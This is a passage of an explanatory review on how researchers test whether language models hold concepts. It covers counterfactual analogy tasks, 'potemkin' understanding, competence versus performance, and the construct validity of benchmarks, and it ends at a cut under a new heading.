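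To test typicality judgements, researchers could collect people's ratings of items that appear in no published norms, then compare how closely a model's ratings match people's on the old and new items. If the correlation fell from 0.63 on the old items to 0.30 on the new ones, while groups of people agreed with each other equally closely on both, memorisation would be a likely explanation.

### Letter strings in a new alphabet

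The best-documented dispute over altered test items concerns analogies. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that GPT-3 solved several kinds of analogy problem as well as people or better. One kind used strings of letters, and GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these problems. They concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to find relational patterns and apply them to new problems.

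Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that many web pages discuss letter-string problems, as Webb and his co-authors had conceded during peer review. Hodel and West made the problems less familiar by doubling the step between letters and by reordering the alphabet to begin x y l k w b f z t n j r q a. The table shows one problem in its original and altered forms.

| Version | Example | Question | Expected answer |
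|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a b c d → a b c e | i j k l → ? | i j k m |
| Double step | a b c d → a b c f | i j k l → ? | i j k n |
| Double step, new alphabet | x y l k → x y l b | t n j r → ? | t n j a |

In the last row, *b* comes two places after *k* in the new alphabet, so the solver has to replace *r* with the letter two places after it, which is *a*. The prompt included the whole alphabet.

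With both changes, GPT-3's accuracy was below 10 percent on four of the six types of problem. It did about as well as before only when it had to delete a repeated letter or sort the letters, neither of which requires finding a new letter. The 121 students who took the same test did well on every version, although Webb had expected the altered problems to be much harder for people too. Hodel and West concluded that GPT-3 does well mainly on problems like those in its training data.

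*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) summarises a similar comparison that Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis ran with 136 people. Their *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a later, larger one with 263 people. Some alphabets in the larger study had between 2 and 20 letters out of place, and others consisted of symbols. In the harder problems, the two strings also differed in other ways. For example, the solver might have to apply a change in letters to a string of numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one.

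| Solver | No added difference | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 36 | 32 | 26 |
| GPT-3 | 49 | 33 | 19 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 18 | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 45 | 27 | 22 | 20 |

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the altered alphabets and worst with symbols. Both people and models did badly on the hardest problems whatever the alphabet, so those problems are of little use for detecting memorisation.

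Lewis and Mitchell also altered a test that Webb and his co-authors had invented, which shows a grid of digits with one missing. When the gap moved from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 percent, while people's rose from 72 to 77 percent. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected either. GPT-4 therefore depended on the layout but not on familiar digits. With the gap in the last position, the answer is the next item in the text, so even a newly invented test may have a format that suits a model trained to predict the next word.

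### Whether the models failed because they can't count

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to Hodel and West and to the smaller study by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that a solver has to work out each letter's position in the new alphabet, and that language models are known to count badly. If so, the models' failures would show a weakness in counting rather than in analogy.

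To test this, they gave the altered problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It solved 40 of 60 problems with a single step and 30 of 60 with a double step. Its accuracy was not significantly different from people's. GPT-4 without code did much worse. Of the 50 errors that GPT-4 made with code, 23 followed a valid rule other than the expected one. For instance, if f g h i becomes f g h j, then e f g h could become e f g j, by the rule "replace the last letter with *j*". In Lewis and Mitchell's smaller study, 39 percent of people's errors were of this kind.

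Hodel and West had published their problems before the training data for this version of GPT-4 ended, so Webb and colleagues also ran two checks for whether the model could have seen them in training. With code, GPT-4 did almost equally well on a second alphabet that nobody had published. Without code, an older version whose training data ended before Hodel and West's paper appeared did about as badly as the newer one.

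Lewis and Mitchell replied in their larger study that people don't need to know that *b* is the sixth letter to see which letter comes next. They also noted that code helped less with sorting letters and repairing a sequence. In their view, failure on the altered problems means that a model relies on similarity to its training data. Webb and colleagues attribute the failure to difficulty with a separate skill.

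The experiment with code can't settle this, because the version of GPT-4 with code could also reason at length before answering, while the version without it had to give only the answer. The extra reasoning may have helped as much as the counting. Still, GPT-4 solved many problems that it can't have memorised, so its failures in the shorter format don't show that it couldn't form such analogies.

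Both sides may also be partly right. The ordinary alphabet appears so often in GPT-4's training data that the model doesn't need to look up which letter follows *l*. An unfamiliar alphabet removes this memorised help but also adds work. The models in the dispute date from 2022 to early 2024, and Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models for later work.

### When an altered test measures a different ability

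A *comprehension check* is a simple question that tests whether a model has understood an altered task. Lewis and Mitchell showed each model an altered alphabet and asked which letter came after or before a given one. For letters affected by the reordering, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one 97 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 named the previous letter correctly only 75 percent of the time. GPT-4 also found the gap in all nine versions of a simple grid, while GPT-3.5 found it in six.

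A model that passes such a check can still fail a problem because the problem involves several steps. If a problem took five look-ups with independent errors, a model that got each one right 97 percent of the time would get all five right 86 percent of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). At 75 percent per look-up, it would get all five right only 24 percent of the time. Trouble with the alphabet could therefore explain many of GPT-3.5's failures, but probably not most of GPT-4's.

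Hodel and West's check was less demanding. They tested GPT-3 on the new alphabet without the double step, and it kept at least 30 percent of its original accuracy on every type of problem but one. They took this as evidence that GPT-3 could handle the new alphabet. But a model that loses up to 70 percent of its accuracy on the check may have trouble with the alphabet itself.

A second safeguard is to test people on the altered version. If their scores also fall, the task has become harder in general, but even if their scores hold up, the change may have made the task harder for models alone.

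An altered concept test can pass both checks and still measure something the original did not. Suppose a prompt describes four invented animals called "morps". Following Rosch and Mervis, we can score each animal by counting how many morps have each of its features and adding up the counts.

| Animal | Features, with the number of morps that have each | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavi | Stripes (3), six legs (3), swims (2) | 8 |
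| Belo | Stripes (3), six legs (3), hums (1) | 7 |
| Runo | Stripes (3), swims (2), horn (1) | 6 |
| Keda | Six legs (3), wings (1), glows (1) | 5 |

If people and a model judge typicality by shared features, they should both rate the tavi as the most typical morp and the keda as the least. The model can't have read these ratings before. A comprehension check could ask which morps have stripes. But all the information is in the prompt, so the test shows whether the model can work out typicality from a list, not whether it has stored the fact that robins are more typical birds than penguins. To test stored knowledge without relying on published answers, researchers need new human ratings of real things.

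### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Definitions are especially easy to memorise because textbooks and websites repeat them. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. After defining a concept, each model had to do three things:

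- decide whether an example fits the concept
- produce an example that meets given conditions
- edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits.

Some of the poems came from competitions held after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorised them.

The models defined concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, they made mistakes about 28 percent of the time when judging examples and 40 percent when producing or editing them. Mancoridis and colleagues call these failures "potemkins", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

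Suppose that people misunderstand haiku in only two ways: some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others think any three-line poem counts. Someone who defines a haiku correctly has made neither mistake, so we can trust them to recognise a haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term *keystone* for a set of questions that people can answer correctly only if they don't misunderstand the concept. A model might misunderstand haiku in a third way that no person does, and it could then answer the keystone questions correctly without having the concept. An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the same ways as people.

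*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this assumption because students often memorise definitions that they can't apply. It also criticises the study for having no human scores, though its author guesses that people would fail less often than the models. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they believe no one who understood the concept would make. These examples are weak support, since someone who can define a dominant strategy may still find it hard to construct a game in which exactly one player has one.

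The post also says the researchers inflated their failure rates by doubling them, and it halves all three. The paper did double the rate for judging examples, which it reports as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. But it states that it rescaled only those values, and its standard errors are consistent with this. With about 30 answers per model, an error rate of 0.43 has a standard error of 0.09, the figure the paper gives for one model's produced examples. The 40 percent figures are therefore ordinary error rates.

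Mancoridis and colleagues also considered whether a correct definition is too small a keystone. When they required models to judge several examples correctly as well, later performance improved only modestly. However, their standard for understanding a concept was strict, because a model had to answer ten further questions correctly. A model that is right 90 percent of the time would get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time.

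In another experiment, the models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time, while OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, did so less than 2 percent of the time. But when the models wrote and answered their own questions based on MMLU, o3-mini's grades differed from the expected ones about a third of the time. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then marked that answer wrong.

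### Later tests on newer models

Tests from 2026 had mixed results. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compared how well two small OpenAI models could describe and carry out strategies in a market game. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 30 percent of the time but carried one out in only 1 of 135 cases. The newer GPT-5-mini carried one out in 7 to 26 percent of cases, depending on the instructions, and with one set of instructions it carried out a correct strategy as often as it described one. Neither model described the strategies reliably, so their failures differ from those of models that define nearly every concept correctly.

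*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) altered the definitions themselves to make them false. All the models it tested accepted the same 69 false definitions. Both reasoning models accepted another 78 that at least one of the other models rejected. One of these described a standby part that takes over after a failure, but omitted that the primary part must be the one that fails. Sometimes a reasoning model identified a problem but still accepted the definition, perhaps because it closely resembled the familiar version. A charitable human reader might also have filled in the missing words.

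Strong models now do very well on short altered questions. In *Historical run · GPT vs Opus · May 2026* (2026), an informal test with 94 questions that included modified riddles, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 each answered 92 or 93 correctly. Such a test can no longer separate these models, and it can't show whether they would do as well on longer problems that require keeping track of an unfamiliar rule.

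### Following the rules of an invented language

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) designed tasks in which familiar word patterns lead to wrong answers. They described the rules of invented languages to GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3. They ran Qwen3 both with and without reasoning. The prompts contained no examples of correct answers, and each model answered each task 50 times.

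In one set of tasks, the models wrote stories in response to three prompts. The first asked for an ordinary English story. The second asked for the same but also listed letter pairs that are rare in English. The third presented those pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The table gives the median percentage of rare pairs among all the letter pairs in a story, after the researchers removed any explanations around it.

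| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, rare pairs listed | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.2 | 57 |
| OLMo 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 71 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0 | 2.1 | 63 |

These models weren't just repeating unusual letters from the prompt. Llama 3, which had no instruction tuning, used hardly any rare pairs even when the prompt asked for the new language.

In a harder task, models translated between two invented languages. The ending "-qw" marked the past tense in one language and the future in the other, so a model that copied the endings would get the tenses wrong. Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes gave exactly the expected translation. In a version that replaced most letters with numbers and punctuation, its translations had a median similarity to the right answer of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0.

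To check whether the test material had appeared in training data, the researchers searched eight open collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers. They found only one of the phrases, in unrelated contexts. The search couldn't cover GPT-4o's private training data, but the result makes memorised answers unlikely, especially for OLMo 2, whose training data was among the collections.

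Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can form abstractions from the meaning of an instruction, rather than just reproduce surface patterns of words. They claim only that models sometimes do this, so a few exact translations of a complex new rule are strong evidence.

They also conclude that people should distrust high benchmark scores. OLMo 2, for example, scored 85.6 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but had no measurable success on the harder translation. They suspect that many benchmarks lack *construct validity*, meaning the benchmarks don't measure the ability they are supposed to.

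The evidence for this second conclusion is weaker. The harder translation combined about 17 rules, and a model that followed each one 90 percent of the time would get all of them right only about 17 percent of the time. No people attempted the translations, so we don't know how many would have succeeded. A comprehension check on each rule would show whether OLMo 2 had misunderstood the individual rules or couldn't combine them.

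## What conflicting results say about what a model knows

In an example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write in this scheme, it produced lines that didn't rhyme, and it then seemed to recognise that they didn't. Many models have mixed results like this, which researchers can interpret in three ways. The model may have no stable concept, it may have the concept but be unable to use it in the test, or the test may be too poor to show whether the model has the concept.

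### Three readings of a mixed record

The case against a stable concept in models rests on a comparison with people, who tend to be consistent even when they misunderstand a concept. Someone who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will write haiku that way and accept them as correct. Mancoridis and colleagues reasoned that a model with a wrong but stable concept would likewise be consistent when judging its own examples, but all nine models they tested sometimes contradicted themselves. A model may therefore use one notion of a haiku when it writes and a different one when it judges. Suresh and colleagues read their results in a similar way, inferring that language models lack a conceptual core.

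The best evidence that models can have knowledge they don't show concerns facts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models on about 1,700 questions with a single right answer, such as who wrote a certain book. They collected about 1,000 answers to each question from each model and measured how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one. If "NYC" and "New York City" are right and three other answers are wrong, there are six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and a model that orders five of them correctly gets 0.83.

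They calculated these scores from the models' word probabilities and also from a linear probe on internal activity, trained on about 2,000 other questions. The probe found 40 percent more knowledge on average, though the gap was 57 percent for Gemma 2 9B and only 14 percent for Llama 3 8B. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

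Part of the probe's advantage may come from its own training, and knowing who wrote a book is different from having a concept. But the result shows that a model can fail to give an answer in a thousand attempts, even when its internal activity favours that answer. GPT-4o's verse may be a similar case. The model could explain the scheme and spot the mistake, so its difficulty may have been in choosing rhymes several words ahead.

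The test may be to blame for conflicting results, because different measures of stability can disagree. The table compares two measures from Mancoridis and colleagues as percentages of cases, and guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Contradicted its own example | Gave its own answer an unexpected grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 25 |
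| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 | 43 |

If both columns measured how stable a model's concepts are, they should rank the models in a similar order. The Spearman correlation between them is about −0.34, which can't be distinguished from chance with only nine models. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* also points out that reasoning models do better on the first measure but not on the second, and offers no explanation. One possible explanation is that each model wrote its own questions for the second measure, and some may have written harder ones.

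### Competence and performance

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to choose between similar readings. They distinguish *competence*, what a creature knows, from *performance*, what it does when tested. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. For example, a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines. In one example, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so they may drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. Other failures remain after a physical limit is removed. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim American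 Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the ability itself.

Firestone recommends three ways to make a comparison between people and machines fairer:

- limit the machine as people are limited
- limit people as the machine is limited
- adapt the task to each of them.

His example of limiting people comes from image recognition. Some networks classify certain patterns of noise as a crossword puzzle, which no person would do unprompted. But these networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from a few of the same labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance. Similarly, if a model in a typicality study gets only one item per prompt, researchers could show people one item at a time. Rosch's students, by contrast, could compare dozens of birds before deciding how typical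 a penguin is.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers readily doubt that a model's success shows competence, but seldom doubt that its failure shows a lack of it. To avoid assuming that models know things as people do, Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They describe three obstacles that can prevent a language model from showing this capacity.

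A model can fail a test because the test demands something unrelated to the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks for an understanding that other people can be mistaken. A model without instruction tuning may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. Demands can also differ between people and models. In a study of deeply nested sentences, people received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models received none. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

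A model may also answer wrongly because it has too little computation available. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can process a question repeatedly before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds.

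The third obstacle is interference between two processes in the same model. Small networks trained on a kind of clock arithmetic had already formed a general method, but memorised answers were still spoiling their results on new problems. Their results improved once further training removed the memorised answers. Interference from a familiar definition may also explain why the reasoning models in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* sometimes noticed the flaw in a false definition but still accepted it.

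### Whether the distinction excuses every failure

One objection is that no result could count against a model, because its defenders could always blame the test. If GPT-3 rates a crocodile and an alligator as dissimilar, they can suggest that the scale was unclear, and if it does so again on a better scale, they can suggest that the examples were bad.

Anyone who claims that a model has hidden competence has to predict which changes will restore success and which won't. Someone who blames GPT-3's poor pairwise ratings on confusing labels predicts that plain labels will bring the ratings closer to its feature lists and triplet choices. If plain labels don't do this, that explanation fails. A useful control is to give the same help to a system that lacks the concept. If that system improves just as much, the changed task may be giving away the answer.

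Demands unrelated to the ability being tested hurt young children's performance more than older children's. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) predicted that such demands would also hurt weaker models more than stronger ones. They gave 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, an easier and a harder version of four kinds of test. For analogies and trick questions, the models chose between given answers in the easier version and had to produce an answer in the harder one. For grammar and next-word prediction, the researchers read the word probabilities directly in the easier version and asked the models a question about the text in the harder one.

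The gap between the two versions was usually larger in smaller models, and this was statistically significant for every kind of test except trick questions. OLMo 7B also showed ability on the easier versions earlier in training. The prediction partly failed, because the gap hardly changed with size in the Pythia family.

But the analogy results are weaker evidence than they look. A model that can't solve a problem may still pick the right answer from a list by luck, but it will hardly ever write that answer unaided. Weak models would therefore show a large gap even if they had no hidden ability. The grammar results don't have this problem, because guessing gives 50 percent in both versions.

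The dispute over analogies with altered alphabets centered on a similar prediction, that GPT-4 would succeed again if it had help with counting. It largely did, but with that help it also had more room to reason.

Firestone also describes a case where removing obstacles didn't help. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. People learned one of these problems from six examples, but the best network still performed at chance after a million. Because the images were simple and people and networks had the same two possible answers, Firestone concluded that the difference was probably deep. Others had suggested that such problems require *feedback*, in which later processing stages send information back to earlier ones. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception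 in humans and machines*, found that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks. So even a careful conclusion that a kind of system lacks an ability may need revision.

### People are inconsistent too

Researchers often compare a model's answers with an ideal of human thought that people themselves don't meet. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation". *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that it threatens the validity of comparisons between people and machines, because critics have examined the machine's score much more closely than the human one. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to dismiss people's mistakes as slips while treating a model's mistakes as evidence that it lacks competence.

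Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, measured how consistent people are. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. People chose the right completion 71 percent of the time on average. In one scenario, a painting is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. The painting is still north of him, but many people got this wrong. They did better when the scenario used Chicago instead of a painting.

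Some changes that should make no difference had large effects. When asked what happens to coffee on the table if Ali turns on the stove, 79 percent of people chose the correct answer, that it gets colder. When the researchers changed the coffee to stew, fewer than 1 percent did.

These errors weren't just lapses of attention. In a second group of 70 people, someone who got a question wrong had about 3.8 times the odds of getting it wrong again later in the session, and some people defended their wrong answers. Studdiford and Lupyan also cite an earlier finding that people who can state the rule for even numbers still consider 798 "less even" than 400.

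The models made mistakes similar to people's. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, Gemma 4 12B's results correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89. Across scenarios that differed only in irrelevant details, such as coffee or stew, the correlation was 0.40. Switching off the attention heads that responded most to irrelevant details weakened the match with people much more than switching off those that responded to abstract relations. The researchers concluded that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. But switching off the detail-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy more, so general damage to the model could explain part of the weaker match.

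People may also have had good reasons for their answers. A story that mentions a stew and then a stove suggests that someone is heating the stew, so a reader may assume the pot moved. We wouldn't conclude from the stew question that people lack a concept of heat, and we should be equally careful about drawing such a conclusion from one odd answer by a model.

The two kinds of inconsistency are therefore partly alike, since both people and models respond to the content of a question when only its logical form should matter. But models can also change their answers when someone adds a space or a few stray characters to the prompt, which would hardly affect a person. Studdiford and Lupyan studied reasoning about events, not whether similarity structures agree between tasks, so human mistakes in that kind of reasoning don't explain why GPT-3's structures agreed less than people's did.

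### What one pass and one failure are worth

A short calculation shows how much mixed results should change a researcher's mind. Suppose 100 systems have a concept and 100 lack it, and each system takes two tests. On each test, 90 percent of the systems with the concept pass, and so do 30 percent of those without it.

Of the 100 systems with the concept, 90 pass the first test, and 9 of these fail the second. Of the 100 without it, 30 pass the first, and 21 of these fail the second. So 30 systems pass the first test and fail the second, and only 9 of them have the concept. This mixed result lowers the probability that a system has the concept from 50 to 30 percent.

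With poorer tests, the same record is much weaker evidence. If 70 percent of the systems with the concept pass and so do 50 percent of those without it, the numbers become 21 and 25, and the probability falls only to 21/46, or 46 percent.

| Pass rate with the concept | Pass rate without it | Probability after one pass and one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 70% | 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% |
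| 60% | 20% | 60% |

A conflict between results can be strong evidence that a model lacks a concept only if the tests discriminate well between systems that have the concept and systems that lack it. The third row shows that good discrimination isn't enough, because when systems with the concept rarely fail and systems without it pass equally rarely, the pass and the failure cancel out. The last row describes a demanding test that even systems with the concept often fail. A pass on that test is much stronger evidence than a failure, so a mixed record suggests that the model has the concept.

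If the tests differ in quality, it matters which one the model failed. If it passes the poor test (second row) and fails the good one (first row), the probability is 7/42, or 17 percent. If it fails the poor test and passes the good one, the probability is 27/42, or 64 percent. A correct definition followed by wrong examples is probably closer to the first case, because a model can memorise a definition.

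Nobody knows these pass rates for real concept tests. Researchers could roughly estimate the pass rate for systems that have a concept by testing people who clearly have it, and the rate for systems that lack it by testing a simple system that clearly does, such as one that only counts word sequences. The human rate may be too high for models, because different things can make them fail a test of a concept they have.

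The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent: once we know whether the system has the concept, the result of one test doesn't help to predict the result of the other. A shared flaw breaks this assumption. With the 90 and 30 percent tests, two independent failures would lower the probability to 2 percent. But if both tests use a rating scale that some systems can't handle, a system that fails one may be bound to fail the other. In that case, the second failure adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 12.5 percent. Similarly, two independent passes would raise the probability to 90 percent. If a system that passes one test always passes the other, for instance because it has memorised both sets of answers, two passes would raise it only to 75 percent.

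When two tests share a flaw, passing one and failing the other can be evidence that a system has a concept or that it lacks it, depending on the flaw. If systems with the concept fail only because of a rating scale that both tests use, they will fail both tests or neither, so a system with a mixed record must lack the concept. If systems without the concept pass only by memorising the answers to both tests, they will also pass both or neither, so a system with a mixed record must have the concept. Real flaws are less extreme, but a researcher has to know what two tests have in common before combining their results.

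Some of Hu and Frank's test items were public before the models' training ended, so the models may have memorised them. Hu and Frank argue that memorisation should help about equally on both versions of a test, so it wouldn't explain the gap between the versions. This is reasonable, but success on both versions still wouldn't be two independent signs of ability.

### Failing to match people and failing to know

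In Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 was right 90 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 87 percent, compared with a human average of 71 percent. Gemma 4 12B was right only 61 percent of the time, but its answers resembled people's more closely because the two stronger models avoided common human mistakes. A researcher who measured knowledge by similarity to people would have wrongly ranked Gemma above both.

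A model's internal processes can also differ from people's without any loss of knowledge. Millière and Rathkopf use "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model can't be truly competent if it solves a problem differently from people. Competence depends on how widely the model's method works. For example, a model with a general method for addition can add, even if no person adds that way, while a model that only stores a huge table of sums can't, because it fails on sums outside the table.

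With typicality, it is less obvious what a model could fail to know, because no fact about birds makes a rating of 4 correct for a penguin. The human ratings are facts about people. Three questions about penguins therefore test different things:

| Question | What a wrong or unusual answer suggests |
|---|---|
| Do penguins lay eggs? | The model may lack a fact about penguins |
| How typical a bird is a penguin? | The model's judgement differs from people's |
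| Would most people call a robin or a penguin the more typical bird? | The model may lack a fact about people |

A model could answer the first and last questions correctly and still rate penguins and robins as equally typical birds. It would know about penguins and what people think of them, but its own ratings would differ from theirs.

The low coherence that Suresh and colleagues found in GPT-3 suggests that the model may organise its knowledge differently from people, but it is much weaker evidence that GPT-3 doesn't know what a crocodile is.

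## What evidence to require before accepting a claim

A model that rates penguins as poor examples of birds may have a concept of birds in which penguins are atypical. Or it may be giving low ratings to rare words, or repeating ratings it has memorised. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what researchers say it measures. Researchers need several kinds of evidence to argue for it, because a construct, such as anxiety or a concept, can't be observed directly.

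### The parts of construct validity

**Content coverage.** A test should sample everything the claim covers. Someone with a concept of birds can tell a bird from a bat, knows what most birds have in common and knows which birds are unusual. A study that collects only typicality ratings tests just the last of these, so it can support a claim about typicality but not one about the whole concept.

**A measure should agree with other tests of the same thing.** If a model's ratings measure typicality, the birds it rates as more typical should also share more features with other birds in the feature lists it writes, as Rosch and Mervis found in people.

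A claim that a test measures one thing needs evidence that its results differ from those of tests of other things. Suppose a model rates 50 birds for typicality and then for how familiar they are to most people. Its typicality ratings correlate at 0.85 with its familiarity ratings, but at only 0.30 with the number of shared features. Both sets of ratings may depend on the same thing, such as how common each bird's name is. People's typicality and familiarity ratings are probably related too, so the researcher needs to know how closely.

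*From Prompts to Constructs* describes a test that lacked this separation. In its stories, a speaker says something hurtful without knowing it, and the right answer is that the speaker didn't know. Llama 2 70B did better than people. But when researchers added stories that implied the speaker did know, the model still tended to answer that the speaker didn't, a bias that had produced correct answers on the original test.

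A valid score should predict what the model does in situations the test didn't include. If a model rates robins as more typical birds than penguins, it should generalise a new property to all birds more readily from robins than from penguins.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often the makers of language-model benchmarks provide such evidence in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then chose 445 and answered 21 questions about each. Two experts independently reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

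In a review of benchmark papers, about 78 percent defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent gave evidence that the benchmark measured the right thing, and 16 percent reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Twelve percent took all their questions from whatever data were easily available, and another 27 percent took some of their questions from such data. The review covers benchmarks in general, so these percentages may not hold for studies of concepts.

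Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations, which apply to concept tests as follows:

1. Define the phenomenon. State whether "concept" means correct answers, human-like answers or an internal structure.
2. Measure only that phenomenon. Check separately whether the model can use the rating scale.
3. Choose representative items, including reworded versions of the same question.
4. If the items come from an older data set, report its weaknesses.
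5. Check for memorised answers and keep some items unpublished.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors. If a model fails mostly on long words, the test may be measuring something other than typicality.
8. Explain why the test is evidence for the claim.

### Reliability first, and more evidence for bigger claims

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin combines two traditions, one concerned with what a score means and the other with whether a change in the experiment caused a change in the answers. Both depend on reliability, because random error limits how strongly a test can correlate with anything else.

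A reliable test can still be invalid. Lin's example is a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading every time and reveals little about the water. Likewise, a model that rates every bird 8 out of 10 would be perfectly consistent, but its ratings wouldn't distinguish one bird from another.

In a table in his companion paper, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin requires more evidence for stronger claims. To describe a model's behaviour, researchers need repeated runs, varied wordings, and evidence of agreement and separation. To claim that a model simulates people, they must also compare it with a defined human population. To claim that it works the way people do, they need to intervene on its internal activity.

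### A network of predicted relations

Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers should write down how they expect a construct to relate to other variables before they build a test. A *nomological network* is a set of such predictions. For typicality, researchers could predict that ratings will rise with shared features, will predict generalisation to the whole category, and will be unrelated to a word's position in the prompt.

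The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. Freiesleben prefers it to two later accounts. Under the first, a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the scores, which he considers too hard to show for language models. Under the second, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies a particular use of the scores, but this gives little help in deciding what the construct is.

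Freiesleben's procedure has four steps. Researchers specify the network, build and validate a test for each narrow task, check whether the scores correlate as predicted, and resolve any conflicts. The last step is difficult because a failed prediction can mean that the test is bad or that the theory is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, since benchmark design is still immature. That is reasonable once or twice, but if researchers always blamed the test, no failed prediction could count against the theory.

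### An attempt to measure validity

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to find the abilities behind the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of BigBenchHard question. The usual method, *factor analysis*, treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error specific to that test. This method produced one dominant factor, which explained 72 percent of the variance the tests shared. Larger models scored higher on this factor.

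Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size. He changed the analysis so that a language model's number of parameters could influence every ability, and accuracy could rise with ability along an S-shaped curve. The new analysis had three main factors, which explained 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance. He concluded that the single general ability had been an illusion.

His own results suggest that the S-shaped curve, rather than model size, split the dominant factor. With the curve but without model size, the factors explained 41, 37 and 14 percent, and adding size barely changed the split.

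The evidence for better prediction is also weak. Kearns left out one kind of question at a time and predicted the best models' scores on it from the other questions. His method's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70 percent of it came from one of the 19 kinds of question.

If larger models do better on both typicality ratings and triplet tests, the two scores will correlate across models even if the tests measure different things. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing for the predicted relations across birds within one model.

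### Where the four papers disagree

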